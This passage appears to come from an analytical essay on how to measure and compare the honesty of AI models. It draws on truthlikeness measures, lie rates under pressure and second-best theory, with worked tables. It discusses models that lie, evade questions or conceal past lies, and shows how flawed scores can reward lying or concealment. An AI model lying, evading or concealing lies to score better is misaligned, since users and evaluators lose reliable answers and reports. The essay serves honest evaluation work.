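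It also has the weakness of the simplest such rule, because "Hot or rainy" does not answer any of the three questions and so scores the same as silence. MASK, which asks about one proposition at a time, likewise records both a vague reply and a refusal as evasion. Whoever writes the list also decides how much each subject counts. Adding the question "Is it rainy and windy?" would count the lie about the wind twice.

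#### When a lie scores better than a vague truth

The likeness measures can score both vague and precise statements. In this example, the model again believes it is hot, rainy and windy, and we measure distances from that world. The min-sum figures in the table are the plain average of the minimum and the sum, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The normalised version with equal weights ranks the statements in the same order.

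| What the model says | Honest? | Average measure | Min-sum measure | Truth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hot and rainy | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hot, rainy and still | No | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Hot or rainy | Yes | 1.17 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Nothing (scored as a tautology) | Yes | 1.5 | 6.0 | 0 |

On both the average and the min-sum measure, the lie about the wind is closer to the model's beliefs than either silence or the truthful but vague "hot or rainy". Both measures let information make up for error, which is reasonable for scientific theories, since a theory that gets two things right out of three can be more useful than one that says almost nothing. But being truthful about the heat and the rain does not make the speaker's claim about the wind any less of a lie.

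"Hot or rainy" is a suspicious answer from a model that knows exactly what the weather is. Anthropic's wider idea of honesty counts such dodging against a model, which is a good reason to mark the vague answer down, but not to put it below the lie. Someone who asks about the wind and hears "hot or rainy" knows that the question is still open and can ask again, while someone who is told there is no wind has no reason to.

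Changing the weights in the min-sum measure can correct the order. In the normalised form of the measure, "hot or rainy" ranks above the lie if γ, the weight on the nearest world, is more than 1.5 times γ′, the weight on the sum. But the weights that rank every lie below silence depend on how many features we use to describe the weather, and that number has nothing to do with honesty.

The truth factor alone does not have this problem. It is zero for every statement that the model's beliefs allow to be true, and above zero for every lie. However, it is also zero, the best score, when the model says nothing or guesses about something on which it has no opinion. A tester who uses it should therefore report separately how informative the model is, much as Hilpinen kept his two factors apart.

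The truth factor also ranks lies by size rather than by dishonesty. Suppose two people each sell a car they believe has done 120,000 miles. The seller who says 90,000 tells a much smaller lie than the one who says 9, but is far more likely to deceive the buyer.

Using expected truthlikeness instead would make matters worse, because the answer with the lowest expected distance from the truth can be one that the speaker knows is false. A developer who rewarded a model for minimising expected distance would sometimes reward it for asserting something it believes is false. This does no harm if the listener expects an approximation, as when someone gives their height to the nearest centimetre, but a listener who takes the answer literally has been told something the model knew was false.

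### Closeness to ideal conduct

People who call one model more honest than another are usually comparing how the models behave in general. An ideal model would never lie in any situation, so we could list some traits of this ideal and count how many each model lacks. Suppose the traits are being truthful under pressure, truthful about its own actions and truthful about its uncertainty. A model that lacks only the first seems closer to the ideal than one that lacks all three.

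Miller's change of vocabulary reverses this ranking too. It keeps the trait of being truthful under pressure but replaces the other two with *consistency* about actions and about uncertainty. A model is consistent about its actions if it is truthful both about them and under pressure, or in neither case. Consistency about uncertainty is defined the same way.

| Trait | Model truthful except under pressure | Model truthful in none of the three |
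|---|---|---|
| Truthful under pressure | No | No |
| Truthful about its actions | Yes | No |
| Truthful about its uncertainty | Yes | No |
| **Failures on the original list** | **1** | **3** |
| Truthful under pressure | No | No |
| Consistent about its actions | No | Yes |
| Consistent about its uncertainty | No | Yes |
| **Failures on the new list** | **3** | **1** |

The ideal model has every trait on both lists, and how a model does on one list determines how it does on the other. The new traits are also less contrived than "minnesotan". Testers have good reason to want a model that behaves the same way in different settings, because it is easier to predict.

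#### Overlapping traits and averages

Real scores also depend on how their designers divide up conduct. Two parts of the Epistemic Honesty Quotient, restraint and avoidance, overlap by definition. As Şenol and colleagues point out, avoidance is simply restraint plus the share of questions that a model answers correctly and without qualification. We can therefore rewrite those two parts of the score:

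0.30 × restraint + 0.45 × avoidance = 0.75 × restraint + 0.45 × unqualified correct answers

Restraint therefore matters much more than its weight of 0.30 suggests. Suppose a model stops declining 10 questions in every 100 and answers them without qualification. These two parts of its score fall by 0.075 if all 10 answers are wrong, but by only 0.03 if all 10 are right. Şenol and colleagues acknowledge that the two parts overlap, but a reader who relied on the weights alone would misjudge what the score measures.

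Averages can also depend on how we group the traits. Romero describes a similar fault in an earlier theory of partial truth, which combined claims two at a time and could give logically equivalent statements different scores, depending on where the brackets were placed. Suppose a model scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three traits. Averaging the first two, and then averaging the result with the third, gives 0.525. Starting with the last two gives 0.675. The same kind of discrepancy arises when a developer puts two traits under one heading and then averages the headings.

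Romero proposes averaging all the elementary claims together or tracking their total weight. This removes the effect of grouping, but somebody still has to choose the claims and the weights. He also accepts that accurate claims can compensate for an important error. In a measure of honesty, a hundred truthful answers about the weather could then outweigh a lie about the dose of a medicine.

#### Two ways to add up lie rates

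Lie rates seem more solid than traits, because testers can count lies. But they can produce a reversal as well:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Lie rate under pressure | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Lie rate without pressure | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| **Sum of the two rates** | **0.40** | **0.62** |
| Mean lie rate | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Effect of pressure (the difference between the rates) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| **Mean rate plus effect of pressure** | **0.40** | **0.33** |

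A perfectly honest model would score zero on every row. Model A is closer to zero if we add the two lie rates, and model B is closer if we add the mean rate and the effect of pressure. Both pairs of numbers contain the same information, and an experimenter might well report the mean and the effect.

This reversal has a weak point, however. Write P for the lie rate under pressure and N for the rate without it. If pressure makes a model lie more often, then

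mean rate + effect of pressure = (P + N)/2 + (P − N) = 1.5P − 0.5N

The minus sign makes the score unsuitable as a measure of honesty, because a model can improve its score by lying more often in ordinary conversation. If model A's ordinary lie rate rose from 0.10 to 0.30, its score would improve from 0.40 to 0.30.

A measure of honesty should never place a model further from the ideal for replacing a lie with an honest answer. A weighted sum of the two lie rates meets this condition only if neither weight is negative. Model A has the lower rate in both situations, so no such sum can put model B ahead. The condition also rules out counting consistency as a separate trait. If the model that failed in all three respects became truthful about its own actions, its failures on the new list would rise from one to two.

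The definition of honesty determines that we should count lies. Nothing in the weather example plays that role, since logic does not determine whether to count mistakes about rain or mistakes about being minnesotan.

#### Whether the purpose settles the traits

The best general reply to Miller's argument here is that the purpose of a comparison determines which traits to count. For example, a hospital may want to know how often a model will lie to its staff. If staff put pressure on the model in a share *s* of their conversations, its overall rate of lying is *s*P + (1 − *s*)N. This is 0.10 + 0.20*s* for model A and 0.30 + 0.02*s* for model B, so model A lies less often whatever *s* is.

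An auditor might have another purpose, such as predicting from one test how a model will behave elsewhere. Model B is better for that, because pressure hardly changes its behaviour. But its predictability gives the auditor no reason to call it more honest.

So the reply works well for models A and B, but less well for a third model, C, which lies at a rate of 0.36 under pressure and 0.05 without it.

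| Share of conversations under pressure | Model A lies | Model C lies |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.0% | 11.2% |
| 45% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% | 23.6% |

A hospital whose staff rarely pressure the model should prefer model C, while a press office that often asks it to shade the truth should prefer model A. Both want to hear fewer lies, and neither is mistaken. Considering purpose can therefore rule out strange lists of traits but still leave more than one ranking. A developer who sells to both hospitals and press offices has to specify the user when saying which of these models is closer to honesty.

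The mix of conditions in a test also sets hidden weights. If a test has five kinds of pressure and one neutral condition, and every condition counts equally, pressure gets five sixths of the weight. Model A would then come out ahead of model C, even if users hardly ever put pressure on either. Combining separate rankings of the models instead of their scores would not help, because Arrow's theorem limits how rankings alone can be combined.

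### Whether nearer is better

Even if one model is closer to honesty, people may not be better off using it. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published their general theory of second best, which casts doubt on the idea that we should get as close as possible to an ideal we cannot reach. Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, gives the example of a cook who wants to make a chocolate cake but has forgotten to buy chocolate. The cook should make something else rather than follow the rest of the recipe.

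Lancaster's own example was an economy with three sectors: a competitive one, a monopoly that nobody can change, and a monopoly that the government regulates. In an ideal economy, every price would equal the cost of producing one more unit. But because the unchangeable monopoly charges more than this, the government should generally let the regulated one charge more too.

The theorem applies when we want to maximise some value that depends on several quantities, and those quantities trade off against each other. At the ideal point, each pair of quantities is in balance, in the sense that

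Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ

Here Fᵢ is how much a little more of quantity *i* adds to the value, and Gᵢ is how much of the available room it uses up. If something prevents one pair from balancing, the other conditions, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable". Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, quotes this passage and argues that the mathematics applies wherever we judge options by several competing criteria, including in the philosophy of science.

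*What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be* (Daoust 2024) gives an example with quantities of apples (*a*), bananas (*b*) and cherries (*c*). Welfare is *ab* + *bc* + *ca*, and the available combinations are those for which a + b²c² + (b² + c²)/4 = 1.

| | Apples | Bananas | Cherries | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.577 | 0.668 | 0.668 | 1.218 |
| Apples and cherries out of balance, bananas and cherries kept in balance | 0.300 | 0.790 | 0.790 | 1.097 |
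| Apples and cherries out of balance, best available | 0.328 | 0.626 | 0.946 | 1.108 |

In the ideal case, there are as many bananas as cherries. Daoust then adds a constraint that puts apples and cherries out of balance. The amounts of bananas and cherries can still be equal, but the middle row, which is not in his paper, shows that this is slightly worse than having more cherries.

Wiens's own example, about freedom (*f*), equality (*e*) and security (*s*), works less well. Its two ideal conditions, f/s = 2se² and f/e = 2es², both simplify to f = 2e²s², so we can't satisfy the second after breaking the first, although he says we could.

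#### Does the theorem apply to honesty?

The theorem of second best applies more narrowly than its reputation suggests. The blog post *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* points out that the theorem concerns the ratios between quantities and assumes that the quantities trade off. Nobody has shown that a model must lie more in ordinary conversation to lie less under pressure. If both lie rates can fall together, the theorem gives no reason to stop reducing either. It is more likely to apply when honesty competes with something else users want, such as a quick answer.

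A more general worry, which does not depend on the theorem, is that different ways of approximating an ideal can conflict. Daoust distinguishes four: getting certain quantities close to their ideal values, getting as much value as possible, copying as many features of the ideal as possible, and preserving as many of its internal relationships as possible. If the ideal party has 100 guests and 100 pieces of cake, but nobody comes, baking 100 pieces copies a feature of the ideal but wastes the cake. It would still be sensible to preserve the relationship of one piece per guest.

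Honesty has features like this. A perfectly honest model never admits to having lied, because it has never lied. A model that sometimes lies but never confesses shares this feature, yet it would be better if it confessed. A tester who listed "never admits to lying" as an ideal trait would be rewarding concealment. *Adversariality and Ideal Argumentation* similarly asks whether people who fall short of ideal argument should still try to copy it.

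The harm a lie does can also depend on how honest the model otherwise is. Suppose a true answer benefits a user who relies on it by 1 unit, and a lie harms that user by 200 units.

| Share of answers that are lies | Do users rely on it? | Average value per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | No | 0 |
| 1% | Yes | −1.01 |
| 0.1% | Yes | 0.80 |

The model that lies in 1% of its answers is much closer to honesty than the one that lies in half of them, but it does more harm because people trust it. A buyer therefore should not assume that a model closer to honesty is safer, at least until its lie rate is very low.

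The blog post argues that the best state we can reach is the one closest to the ideal if each feature is valuable in itself, contributes separately to the total, and is always better in larger amounts. This is right if we measure closeness by value, but it may fail if we measure it by raw amounts, so the argument works only once we have settled how much weight each feature gets. Suppose one model lies about the weather and about medicines at a rate of 0.10 each, while another lies about the weather at 0.20 and about medicines at 0.05. The first has the smaller total, 0.20 against 0.25. But if a lie about medicines is ten times as bad as one about the weather, the second is better, with a weighted total of 0.70 against 1.10.

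Wiens (2016) concludes in *Assessing ideal theories* that, in politics, second-best theory does not give a compelling general reason to stop aiming at ideals, but that it does require people who aim at them to study causes and compare alternatives. For AI models, that would mean finding out how users respond when a model becomes more honest in one respect, as well as measuring the change in the model.

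### Claims that survive

Different accounts of truthlikeness can support different claims, most of them narrower than "closer to honesty":

| Account | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| Popper's definition, applied to beliefs | This guess goes less far beyond the model's beliefs than that one |
| Consequence approach, with a fixed list of questions | On this list, these answers contradict fewer of the model's beliefs |
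| Average or min-sum measure | This statement tells us more of what the model believes, after allowing for error |
| Truth factor | This statement is a lie and that one is not, or this lie is further from what the model believes |
| Expected truthlikeness | On the evidence, this answer is probably closer to the facts |

For whole models, the safest claim is that one is better than another on every item of a stated list, as model A is better than model B on both lie rates. This claim needs no weights, but replacing a lie with an honest answer must never make any item on the list worse, so the list cannot include "effect of pressure". The differences must also be large enough to trust. If testers estimated each lie rate from 1,000 prompts, chance alone could easily produce the gap between 0.30 and 0.32.

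A model will seldom score better than another on every item of a long list, so the next best claim is that it scores better overall under every defensible weighting of the items. Model C lies more than model A under pressure, but it lies less overall for anyone who puts pressure on it in fewer than 45% of conversations. If all the hospitals that might buy model C are well below that figure, its developer can tell them that it will lie to them less often than model A would. The developer must then say which weightings it considered and why it left out the others.

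Anthropic limited its claim about Mythos 5.1 to honesty under pressure. Developers could go further and publish a separate lie rate for each situation they test, along with how often the model evades questions. A hospital and a press office could then each apply their own weights to these rates.
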